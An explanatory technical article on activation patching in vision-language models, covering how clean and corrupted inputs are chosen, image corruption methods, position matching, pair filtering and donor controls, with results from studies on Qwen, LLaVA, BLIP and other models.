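# Activation patching in vision-language models: clean and corrupted runs, donor regions and restoration scores

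## How a vision-language model processes an image, and what patching changes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. Activation patching is a method for finding which of the network's internal states carry the information behind a given answer. The experimenter runs the model on one input, stores some of the vectors it computes (its activations), and copies them into a second run on a different input. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's, the copied vectors carried something the answer depends on.

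Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, developed activation patching on text-only language models. In a vision-language model, many positions correspond to a known part of the image, so researchers can also patch the activations for a specific region, such as a road sign in a photograph or the top of one bar in a chart.

### From pixels to an answer

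Suppose someone gives a bar chart to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba used in many patching experiments, and asks for the value of one bar. The model consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes each part in detail.

The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each one into a vector. In 28 of its 32 layers, patches exchange information only within windows of 112 by 112 pixels. In the other four, every patch can exchange information with every other. After the last layer, the vector for a patch at the top of a bar can hold information about the axis or a neighbouring bar as well as about its own pixels.

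The connector shortens the sequence by joining the vectors of every four adjacent patches and passing them through a small network. For each group, the network outputs an image token, a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the same width as the language model's word vectors. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, gave this model charts of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels. Each chart yields a 96 by 96 grid of patches, which the connector reduces to a 48 by 48 grid of 2,304 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

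The image tokens now sit next to the question in the prompt, and the language model processes them like any other token embeddings, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for this model family. They enter just before the first language-model layer, at a point called the projected site.

From here on, every position in the prompt, whether it holds a piece of the chart or a piece of a word, has a vector called its residual stream, which each of the 28 layers reads and adds its output to. A position's vector after layer 10 is therefore the sum of its initial vector and the outputs of the first ten layers. These outputs come from two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it may read from and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the residual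 stream. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, information can therefore flow from the image tokens to the question tokens, but not the reverse.

The model produces its answer at the final token of the prompt. There it converts the residual stream into one logit for each of the roughly 152,000 entries in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and the higher it is relative to the others, the more probable that entry is as the next piece of text. (If a number such as 20 takes more than one token, the model appends the first and repeats the process.) Information from the chart must reach the final token before this conversion, either directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens.

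### Where the image enters the language model

Other models vary this arrangement, which affects where an experimenter can patch. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of them. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps all 576 of its encoder's patches as image tokens, whereas InternVL3.5-8B merges 1,024 patches into 256 tokens and Mistral Small 3.1 passes on only 81 tokens. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder, so a linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into a 48-layer language model. All seven models still put image tokens in the prompt, so an experimenter can overwrite them at the projected site or after any later layer.

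Some models keep the image outside the prompt. Their text positions receive image information through cross-attention layers, whose heads attend to a separate set of image vectors instead of other positions in the prompt. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of Llama-3.2-Vision's 40 layers are of this kind. The model's language layers hold no residual stream for any piece of the image, so "the bar's tokens after layer 20" do not exist there. An experimenter can still replace the image vectors that the cross-attention layers use, or the output that such a layer writes at the text positions. Liu and colleagues patched layer outputs at the text positions, and needed a separate adapter for each of their four model families. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the component whose effect most favoured correct answers over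 hallucinated ones was a cross-attention layer.

Models with the same vision encoder can process image tokens differently. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 share an encoder, and both pool 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens. Gemma 3 places those tokens in the prompt of its decoder, which generates the answer. T5Gemma 2 feeds them into a second encoder together with the text, and each decoder block then uses that encoder's final states. An experimenter can therefore follow an image token through all of Gemma 3's language layers, but only to the end of the second encoder in T5Gemma 2.

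Qwen3-VL, the successor of Qwen2.5-VL, raises a subtler difficulty because it puts image tokens in the prompt and also adds image features inside the language model. The Qwen Team (2025) describes this method, taken from an earlier model called DeepStack, in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Separate connectors project features from three levels of the vision encoder, and the model adds the results to the hidden states of its first three language layers. Liu and colleagues class Qwen3-VL among models that simply concatenate image and text, which leaves out these added features. If an experimenter overwrites only the image tokens at the projected site, the first three language layers will still add features from the unpatched image.

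How much that matters depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to either the input or the later layers. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object's colour changed when only the later layers received the altered version, compared with 5% when only the input did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, altering only the input changed 65–74% of answers, while altering only the later layers changed none. A patch at the projected site would therefore probably capture most of the colour information in Qwen3-VL but miss nearly all of it in DeepStack.

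The relative influence of the image features supplied at the input and those injected later can change even within one model. When Du and colleagues removed colour from the image at the input, in simple synthetic scenes, the later features had a stronger effect on the choice between two colours in all four models they tested. It seems safer to patch both sets of features together, or to overwrite the residual stream after the last injection, when it contains both.

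### Three runs and two charts

Suppose two bar charts are identical except for one bar, which reaches 20 in the first chart and 25 in the second. An experimenter uses the same question to ask the model for that bar's value in each chart, and the model answers correctly both times. The experimenter wants to know which of the model's internal states determine whether it answers "20" or "25".

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three forward passes, each a complete computation from input to output.

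1. In the clean run, the model processes the first chart and answers 20. The experimenter stores the vectors at the image-token positions, at the projected site and after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second chart and answers 25. "Corrupted" is the usual word for the altered input even when, as here, nothing is wrong with it; other experiments blur the image or add noise. The experimenter records how strongly the model favours 25 over 20.
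3. In the patched run, the model processes the second chart again. At one chosen site the experimenter overwrites the vectors at some positions with those from the clean run, and the rest of the computation proceeds as usual.

Bhutani and colleagues write the replacement as a formula. Let *S* be the set of selected positions and *h* the vector at position *i* at the chosen site. Then the patched vector is

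$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{clean}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_i^{\text{corrupted}} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

This describes only the site of the patch. In later layers, vectors outside *S* can also change, because attention heads carry the inserted information to other positions. The model's weights, the pixels and the question stay the same.

The experimenter then compares the patched run with the other two, usually by computing the fraction of the gap between them that the patch closed. If the selected tokens cover the top of the bar, where the charts differ, the answer should move from 25 towards 20. Patching the tokens that cover the chart's title should change the answer little. It may still change slightly, because the vision encoder mixes information across the picture, so the title's vectors can differ between the two runs even though its pixels are identical.

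In a model like Qwen2.5-VL, overwriting every image token at the projected site must turn the patched run into the clean run, since the question is the same and nothing of the second chart remains. Bhutani and colleagues used a test of this kind to check their software, in which restoring all the clean states at the first point they could patch had to bring back the clean answer. They also checked that the replacement code actually ran, because a patch that silently fails gives the same result as a patch at a site that does not matter.

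A patch's effect depends on its layer as well as its position. In the convention of Bhutani and colleagues, a patch at layer 15 replaces that layer's output after the layer has added its contribution to the residual stream. By then the question's tokens have had 15 layers to take up the value 25 from the second chart, and patching the image tokens does not replace the question tokens' activations. If such a patch fails to restore the 20, the bar's tokens may still have been essential a few layers earlier.

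The choice of what to copy also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish patching the whole residual stream at a position from patching the output of one MLP or one attention head, and advise starting with the whole residual stream. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) shows that the two can give very different results. On questions about the direction of one object from another, patching single heads in the vision encoder restored very little of the clean answer, while patching the input to the first language layer, which is the vision encoder's final output, restored 98–100% of it. The encoder therefore supplied the information, but no single head in it carried much on its own.

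The model runs again for each new token, so longer answers require deciding whether to reapply the patch on each pass. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) studied tasks in which the answer is a set of items. They turned off the caching that normally saves a model from recomputing its prompt, and reapplied the patch to the selected prompt positions on every pass.

Niu and colleagues ran an experiment much like the two-chart one. They generated 500 charts and changed the height of a bar by exactly one step of the vertical axis. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 97.6% of the bars in the original charts correctly, and InternVL3.5-8B read 97.3%. With a one-step change in height, each model read both charts in a pair correctly about 95% of the time. High accuracy helps because the researchers kept only pairs in which both models read both charts correctly, so each patch was meant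 to change one known answer to another.

### Names for the runs and for the method

The donor is the run that supplies the stored states, and the receiver is the run whose states they replace. In the chart example, the clean run is the donor and the corrupted run is the receiver. An experimenter can also swap the roles and copy corrupted states into a clean run to see whether the model still answers correctly.

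These roles have no standard names. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses the terms source and target, while Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, copy states from a "counterfactual" input into an "original" one.

| Work | Donor | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Nanda | source | destination, base |
| *How VLMs Plan What's Next* | source | target |
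| Dai and colleagues | donor | recipient |
| Niu and colleagues | donor, original | receiver, counterfactual |
| Salazar and colleagues | counterfactual | original |

The last two rows are easy to confuse when comparing results, because "original" means the donor in one and the receiver in the other. "Source" and "destination" are also ambiguous. In descriptions of attention, they mean the position a head reads from and the position it writes to, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is unrelated to their meaning in patching.

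Other names for activation patching include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding "causal tracing" because some authors use it for any patch of clean states into a corrupted run, while others use it only when the input is corrupted with random noise.

### From text models to images

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a technique associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), which traced how components of GPT-2 models transmit grammatical gender bias. They argued for intervening on the model because the older practice of probing, which trains a small classifier to detect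 a property in a model's vectors, shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

Kevin Meng and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the tokens that name a sentence's subject, so that the model could no longer recall the fact, and then restored clean states at one place after another. According to Zhang and Nanda's summary, models recall facts in the MLPs of their middle layers while processing the last token of the subject. Patching has since become a central tool of the field. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cites both studies alongside later work that uses patching to trace circuits, groups of components that together produce a behaviour.

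Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) were the first to adapt activation patching to a vision-language model, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied BLIP, an older model in which a question encoder reads the image through cross-attention and an answer decoder then produces a single word. They chose questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time. They corrupted the image by multiplying all 577 of its patch embeddings by random noise, then restored clean states in the question encoder and the answer decoder, one token at one layer at a time. On average over 200 examples, restoring a state in the question encoder had much effect only at the last of its 12 layers, while in the decoder the last three layers stood out.

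Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and language separately until the very end, or that its final layers might override what the earlier ones contributed. The architecture lends some support to the second explanation. Every layer of BLIP's question encoder has its own cross-attention to the image, and the image stayed noisy throughout these experiments, so each layer after an early patch could overwrite the repair with corrupted information. The sweep covered no image positions because BLIP's question encoder has none.

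Later experiments have mostly used models with image tokens in the prompt, where researchers can patch the activations at those tokens directly. Patching only the last token is common in text models, but in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), it left 90–98% of vision-language models' outputs unchanged. In the three largest models tested, patching the image tokens alone had the same effect as patching the entire sequence.

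The experiments have also grown in scale. Liu and colleagues patched attention and MLP components in five models on 1,000 questions each, which took two to 18 hours per model. Salazar and colleagues used pairs of images with different correct answers instead of noise. They patched the image tokens, the question's tokens and the final token separately at every layer to trace how visual information passes from one group to the next.

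## Choosing the clean and corrupted inputs

A patch can change the answer only if the vectors it inserts differ from those it replaces. In the two-chart example, the model needs the axis to read the bar, but patching the axis labels changes almost nothing because their vectors are nearly the same in both runs. This result doesn't show that the model ignores the axis. The experiment can identify only the states that handle the difference between its two inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what it tests.

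Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of the other prompt affects which states patching picks out. Pairing it with an Italian translation picks out the states that track the language, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out those that track the landmark. If one prompt asks for the city and the other for the country, patching picks out the states that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between the prompts while exploring, because these make it easier to tell what each component tracks, and a wider range of differences when testing a finished account of how the model works.

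In text, an experimenter can often change one fact by swapping one word. A photograph has no equivalent of a word to swap, and several studies corrupt the whole image instead.

### Damaging the whole image

The easiest way to corrupt an input is to add random noise. Liu and colleagues add it to every image token before the first language layer, at a strength of three standard deviations, which is enough to reduce the model's performance to chance. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) instead adds noise to the pixels of 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the vision encoder, too, processes a noisy picture.

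Adding noise to the image works with any image and question, and doesn't require a second picture. If restoring a state from the clean run brings the correct answer back, that state carried image information needed for the answer. But noise damages the objects, their colours, their positions and the background all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these the state carried. Unlike a second picture, a noisy image also has no correct answer of its own, so the experimenter has to pick a wrong answer to compare with the right one.

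The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a text model can recover the right answer without any patch. In BLIP, Palit and colleagues found that performance did not fall steadily as they increased the noise, and left the reason as an open question.

A plain black, white or grey image removes the content without adding a random texture. It suits a more basic question, namely whether the answer depended on the image at all. Bhutani and colleagues overwrote clean image tokens with those from a grey image of the same size. Some answers stayed correct even when they did this at the very start of the language model, so the model must have guessed them or worked them out from the question. To discount such answers, they rescaled the results. If ρ(ℓ) is the share of answers that stay correct after a replacement at layer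 ℓ, the share of image-dependent answers that survive is

$$B(\ell) = \frac{\rho(\ell) - \rho(0)}{1 - \rho(0)}$$

Suppose 40% of answers stay correct with no image and 70% stay correct after a replacement at layer 12. Then *B* is 0.5, meaning that half of the answers that needed the image are still correct after the replacement.

Salazar and colleagues tested whether patching results depend on corrupting the input with noise or a plain image. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B a corrupted image and restored the clean states of the text positions at every layer. On questions about relations and locations, the model answered correctly about 95–97% of the time, whichever corruption they used. On recognition questions, it reached 92% with a black or white image but only 82% with noise. They regard the finding as robust, and the broad pattern holds, but the ten-point gap could mislead someone who used only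 noise to compare recognition with other tasks.

Blur, low light and compression are milder corruptions that a camera could plausibly produce. The scene often stays recognisable, and the corrupted run fails because some detail is missing. Bhutani and colleagues looked for the mildest setting that lowered each model's accuracy by 15 points, so that one type of damage would not look different merely because it was stronger. They then measured the repair limit, the layer after which restoring all the image tokens recovers less than half of what it recovers at the language model's input. Across blur, noise and low light, a model's repair limit varied by at most 1.44 layers on one set of questions and 1.10 on another.

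All three corruptions affect the whole picture, so none can isolate a single fact. They also have to be synthetic, because testing repair requires a clean version of the same image to supply donor states. Bhutani and colleagues could not test repair on their 543 photographs taken in real low light, which had no clean versions.

### What noise does to a text model

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda documented a further problem with noise in text models. They compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Each is an ordinary prompt with a clear answer.

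They began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts, and restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the claim by Meng and colleagues that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across group sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

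Zhang and Nanda then used a task whose circuit other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", and patched one attention head at a time.

Token replacement and noise identified different heads when Zhang and Nanda scored patches by the probability of the right name. Token replacement detected one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two main heads that respond to a repeated name, which token replacement missed. Noise also marked a head in the first layer as harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful.

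They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data, which stops some of its parts from working normally. The name-copying heads provide some evidence for this. On clean prompts, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After token replacement, they behave much the same way, with the names' roles swapped. After noise is added, they place 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

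Patching also repairs damage from noise less well than damage from token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally guide the name-copying heads, the model fully recovered its preference for the right name after token replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49).

They describe this evidence as tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They recommend using token replacement whenever possible, and considering noise when no comparable words exist or the tokens cannot be lined up.

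The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. When the first two names in the sentence were corrupted instead of the third, almost every technique found all three name-copying heads.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, built an image counterpart to token replacement called NOTICE. It takes photographs from existing datasets and pairs those whose labels differ in one respect. A pair might match a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, an object with the same kind of object in a different state, or a happy face with an angry one. The model then chooses between two options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

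Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In BLIP, patching with matched photographs showed effects in the MLPs of the middle layers, whereas patching with Gaussian noise showed effects only in those of the last layers. The late-layer effects that Palit and colleagues found in BLIP may therefore be partly due to their use of noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint one element of a photograph, and the results closely resembled those from matched photographs.

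They take the middle-layer pattern as a sign that their method works better than noise, because research on text models had found middle layers important. This support is weaker than it looks, because Meng and colleagues used noise in part of that research, and Zhang and Nanda found that the middle-layer peak nearly disappeared without noise. The agreement between matched and repainted photographs seems more convincing, since the two kinds of photograph have different flaws.

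Two photographs of different animals also differ in background, lighting, pose and framing. A patch can carry those differences across along with the animal, although Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that vision encoders cope well with such variation. A repainted image keeps more of the original scene but may contain artefacts, such as a hand with extra fingers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used NOTICE and found a few attention heads that had large effects in all three datasets. BLIP has three of these heads. One links a word to the matching part of the picture, and another usually directs attention away from that part. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for changes to both image and text mainly reduce attention to uninformative patches that would otherwise dominate. The researchers assigned these roles by inspecting attention maps, so the roles are less certain than the effects.

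In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tried to change only the part of each image relevant to the question. They took questions from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, and had GPT-4o change one detail in each, such as "red" to "green". A segmentation model outlined the relevant region, and an image editor repainted only that region to match the new question. Wang and colleagues inspected the edits and discarded about 10% because the editor had failed or altered something else.

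Their sample contains 12,647 questions with two possible answers: 2,800 about attributes such as colour, 4,902 about objects and 4,945 about relations. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B appeared to connect objects in the image with words in the question at around layers 5–10, and attributes and relations at around layers 9–15. However, changing what one object is doing to another may require editing more of the image than changing a colour, so some of this difference could reflect the size of the edit.

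At the final token, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential MLP layer in both LLaVA (layers 16 and 18) and InstructBLIP (layers 13 and 23). Wang and colleagues suggest that attention retrieves the relevant evidence and the MLPs then do more to determine the answer.

They also masked attention heads one at a time. The heads that helped with correct answers mostly differed between objects, attributes and relations, while the harmful heads tended to be the same for all three. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% on the same questions they had used to choose the heads. When they chose heads using only 10% of the data, the gain shrank to 2.7 points.

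Researchers can also avoid editing photographs. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* uses drawings, rendered 3D scenes and photographs in which two objects trade places. The question stays the same, but the right answer changes, for example from "left" to "right". The contrast isolates the arrangement of the objects because the objects do not change, although at least two regions of the picture have different contents.

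### One image, two prompts

An experimenter can also leave the image alone and change the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt asks what colour the strawberry is in the picture (blue), and the other asks what colour a strawberry usually is (red).

Both runs use the same picture, so comparing them isolates the states that determine whether the model answers from the image or from memory. The wording differs between the runs, however, so a patch may also carry over other effects of the phrasing.

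A pair of inputs with the same image but different questions cannot show where the model represents the blue in the image. If the image comes first and its tokens cannot attend to the question, their vectors are identical in both runs, so swapping them has no effect. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt instead.

### Five hundred charts

Synthetic charts allow much tighter control than photographs. Niu and colleagues use 500 bar charts, each with one to three series in four to six categories and an axis that starts at zero. The series and categories have made-up names such as "Tiga" and "Beja", so the model cannot rely on facts about them learned in training. Asking for the exact value of every bar gives 5,932 queries.

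Niu and colleagues drew every chart element in a fixed place and turned off the plotting features that shift or crop a chart to fit its labels, so editing one label does not move the bars. They made four kinds of edit to the charts. In the table below, a pair of charts is usable if both models read both charts correctly and the two charts have different answers.

| Edit | What changes | Both charts read correctly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both charts read correctly, InternVL3.5-8B | Usable pairs |
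|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar height | The bar rises or falls by one axis step | 95% | 95% | 5,408 |
| Axis scale | Every number on the axis doubles, but the bars stay as drawn | 72% | 85% | 3,720 |
| Legend | The bar's series swaps legend entries with another series | 95% | 95% | 5,121 |
| Category labels | The bar's category swaps labels with another category | 96% | 95% | 5,397 |

Doubling the axis is clearly harder for both models, probably because the bar keeps its height while its value doubles. Each unit then covers half as many pixels, so the model has to measure the bar more precisely to give the exact number.

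Niu and colleagues also made edits that should not affect the answer, such as changing a different bar or swapping two labels unrelated to the queried one. In more than 99% of these pairs, the model was either right about both charts or wrong about both. The legend result is somewhat inflated because 2,494 of its 5,932 pairs were identical images, from charts with too few series for such a swap. The axis edit has no such control because it changes the value of every bar.

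Three further conditions keep the chart fixed and change the question, replacing the name of the category, the series or both. Each condition uses 500 selected pairs. The bar-height, legend and category-label experiments all start from the same 500 queries, so they can be compared query by query.

A separate set of charts varies both the height of a bar and the scale of the axis. Each family has four charts, one for each combination of two heights and two scales. If the bar's value in the first chart is *v* and one axis step is *s*, the four answers are *v*, *v* + *s*, 2*v* and 2(*v* + *s*). Niu and colleagues generated 10,000 families, found 4,903 in which both models read all four charts correctly, and selected 500 for patching. With these families, they could take the bar's height from one donor and the axis from another.

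### Making the positions match

Patching works position by position, so the two runs need matching positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of text models, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting or inserting words changes the number of tokens. It also excludes any remaining pair whose token counts differ. When Niu and colleagues changed a name in the question, they chose a replacement that occupied the same token positions.

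The clean and corrupted images must yield the same number of tokens. In some models, including Qwen2-VL, this number depends on image size, so Bhutani and colleagues gave both images in a pair the same pixel budget.

Patching a region requires the two images to have matching layouts as well as equal numbers of tokens. In the two charts, a given token covers the same part of the chart in both versions. In the puppy and goat photographs, it might cover grass in one and an ear in the other. An experimenter can still patch the question's tokens or the whole image with such a pair, but it is much harder to tell which part of the picture mattered.

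### Keeping pairs the model answers as intended

Many of these studies also discard pairs on the basis of the model's unpatched answers. With counterfactual images, the model usually has to answer both correctly. *Projective Steering* gives the reasons for questions with two possible answers:

- If the model gives the same answer to both images, it is wrong about one of them and may simply favour that word.
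- If it is wrong about the clean image, there is no correct behaviour to restore.
- If it is wrong about the corrupted image, it already gives the clean answer before any patch.
- If it is wrong about both, the patch would restore a mistake.

The rule is different for blurred or noisy images, because the correct answer stays the same. The model must answer correctly for the clean image and incorrectly for the damaged one. Bhutani and colleagues also repeated questions with the options in different orders and took the majority answer, counting ties as failures. This makes a pair less likely to qualify through a lucky guess.

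Even when the answers are correct, patching results can mislead if one word is the clean answer too often. Suppose the clean image always shows a cup on the left, and patching a certain head raises the score of the word "left" whatever the picture shows. Every patched run will move towards the clean answer, and the head will seem to carry the cup's position. If "left" is the clean answer in half the pairs and "right" in the other half, the effect raises the restoration score in one half and lowers it in the other, so it largely cancels out in the average.

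*Projective Steering* balances its clean answers in this way. Niu and colleagues did something similar with the direction of their edits. The bar rises in 268 of the 500 bar-height pairs and falls in 232.

Filtering on success limits the results to how the model works when it answers correctly, and it may fail for reasons that don't appear in these pairs. The remaining pairs represent harder tasks less well. Only 63% of the axis pairs were usable, compared with 89–91% for the other three chart edits.

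The loss is greater in the study by Lietzow and colleagues, who kept only pictures for which the model answered both prompts correctly. When the picture showed the wrong colour, their five models gave the usual colour only 18–56% of the time. That leaves at most about 83 of the 469 pictures for the weakest model, all from the minority of cases in which it answered from memory despite the image.

Niu and colleagues checked that their selected queries still covered a wide range, with answers from 2 to 55 and bars from 8% to 92% of the axis height. The sample therefore isn't limited to a few easy heights, though the charts could still be easier in other ways. Requiring two models to succeed narrows the sample further. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read both charts correctly in 4,272 axis pairs and InternVL3.5-8B in 5,039, but only 3,720 pairs were usable for both models.

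## Choosing the donor run and its controls

Patching copies whole vectors, which rarely contain only the fact under study. In the two-chart example, the clean run's vectors for the top of the bar contain its height and everything else the model has stored at those positions by the chosen layer. If patching them changes the answer from 25 to 20, any of that content could be responsible. The choice of donor determines which of these explanations an experiment can rule out.

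### What comes with a donor state

Some of the extra content in a patch comes from the surrounding donor image, such as the axis or a neighbouring bar. If the two charts match outside the patched region, this content adds little that the receiver didn't already have. But the donor's surroundings can also conflict with the receiver's. For instance, a bar's tokens may carry traces of an axis that runs to 60 into a chart whose axis runs to 120. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this problem as one reason to combine patching with other tests.

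A patch may transfer only part of the donor's position information. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes patches between runs on the same video with its frames in order and shuffled. The patches replace the vectors at the video's tokens but leave the receiver's position indices unchanged, because the model applies those indices inside each attention layer. After the patch, the model therefore uses the receiver's positions for the inserted vectors. However, those vectors may still hold traces of the donor's positions, which the donor's earlier layers used to compute them.

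A patch can also succeed through an answer transplant, in which the donor state already contains the finished answer and the receiver only passes it on. The clearest case is patching the state of the last prompt token after the last layer. The model converts that vector directly into logits, so copying it from the clean run makes the patched run answer 20 whatever the second chart shows. This restores the answer completely but provides no evidence about how the model reads a bar.

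An answer transplant is harder to spot at the image tokens. The two charts have the same axis, so the model could work out the value 20 early on and store it at the bar's tokens. Patching those tokens would then copy the answer itself. Alternatively, the tokens might carry only the bar's height, which later layers compare with the axis. Both explanations predict that patching the bar will restore the 20 and that patching the title will not, so this result can't show whether the tokens hold the height or the answer.

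### Matched and mismatched donors

One control is to repeat the patch with a mismatched donor, a clean run on an unrelated input. Dai and colleagues used this control to study why models that read every fact in an image still combine the facts badly. Their images show a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. In the four-card puzzles, the model must find the only set of three compatible items that fits the budgets, includes a required colour and respects a limit on one type. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every card correctly when shown them one at a time, but chose a valid set in only 53% of the four-card puzzles and 5.75% of the eight-card ones.

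Dai and colleagues created each corrupted input by making one wrong item look attractive, with a low cost and weight, a high value and the required colour. The item remained incompatible with the others, so the correct answer stayed the same. They kept pairs in which the model solved the original puzzle and failed the edited one. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 145 of 1,000 four-card pairs met this condition, and they patched 99. In another 78 pairs, the model failed the original and solved the edited version, so the edit did not always make the puzzle harder.

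Each failed run received states from two donors in turn. The matched donor was the clean run on the same puzzle before the edit. The mismatched donor was a clean run on a different puzzle with the same number of cards, a compatible prompt length and a different solution. Dai and colleagues measured the difference between them with a donor contrast:

$$D(\ell, S) = \frac{m(\ell, S) - u(\ell, S)}{N}$$

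Here *N* is the number of failed runs, ℓ is the layer and *S* is the set of patched positions. The patched answer satisfies every constraint in *m* runs with the matched donor and in *u* runs with the mismatched donor. A contrast of 1 means that the matched donor always repairs the answer and the mismatched donor never does.

Dai and colleagues got these results from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 99 four-card pairs when they replaced every position in the prompt. The model's layers, which they call blocks, are numbered from 0 to 35.

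| Patched after | Valid answers, matched donor | Valid answers, mismatched donor | Donor contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 95.96% | 0% | 0.960 |
| Block 24 | 87.88% | 0% | 0.879 |
| Block 27 | 3.03% | 2.02% | 0.010 |

The high recovery at block 0 is almost guaranteed, because replacing the whole prompt after the first layer removes nearly all of the edited puzzle, so the model is in effect solving the original one. The result at block 24 is more informative. By then the model has done two-thirds of its processing on the edited puzzle, yet patching in the clean states still corrects most answers.

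The zeros for mismatched donors are below chance, since a random choice of three items from four would be valid a quarter of the time. A mismatched donor has a different solution, which must include the item that the receiver should leave out, so a model that simply gave the donor's answer would score exactly 0.

Results from larger puzzles also fit this explanation. Their solutions still contain three items, so an unrelated solution would leave out the distracting item about half the time with six cards and 62.5% of the time with eight. After a mismatched patch of the whole prompt at block 24, Qwen2.5-VL-3B left it out 53% and 63% of the time, respectively. Choosing items arbitrarily would give similar rates, but it would not explain the rate of zero with four cards.

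The contrast therefore shows that recovery depends on using the right donor, but it doesn't rule out an answer transplant. The clean run's answer is also the correct answer to the edited puzzle, so a matched patch scores the same whether it repairs the evidence or supplies a finished solution. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the clean states already contained a complete solution.

The collapse by block 27 is probably due partly to the answer format. The model must reply with a JSON object, so the item names come several tokens into its output. Dai and colleagues patched the prompt but not the generated tokens, which by block 27 have already had 27 layers in which to attend to the edited puzzle. With a single-token answer, the same patch would succeed even after the last layer, because it would transplant the answer itself.

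Patching only the image tokens at block 24 gave a donor contrast of 0.374, and patching only the text tokens (the rest of the prompt) gave 0.364, compared with 0.879 for the whole prompt. Each partial patch leaves the other group in its corrupted state, which may explain why the two contrasts add up to less than the effect of patching everything. More generally, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* shows that the effects of patching two sites separately do not determine the effect of patching both. The text tokens are defined by their position, and by block 24 those positions can hold information from the image.

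The evidence for the other four models is much thinner. The table gives the number of pairs that Dai and colleagues patched.

| Model | Four cards | Six cards | Eight cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 15 | 13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60 | 16 | 11 |

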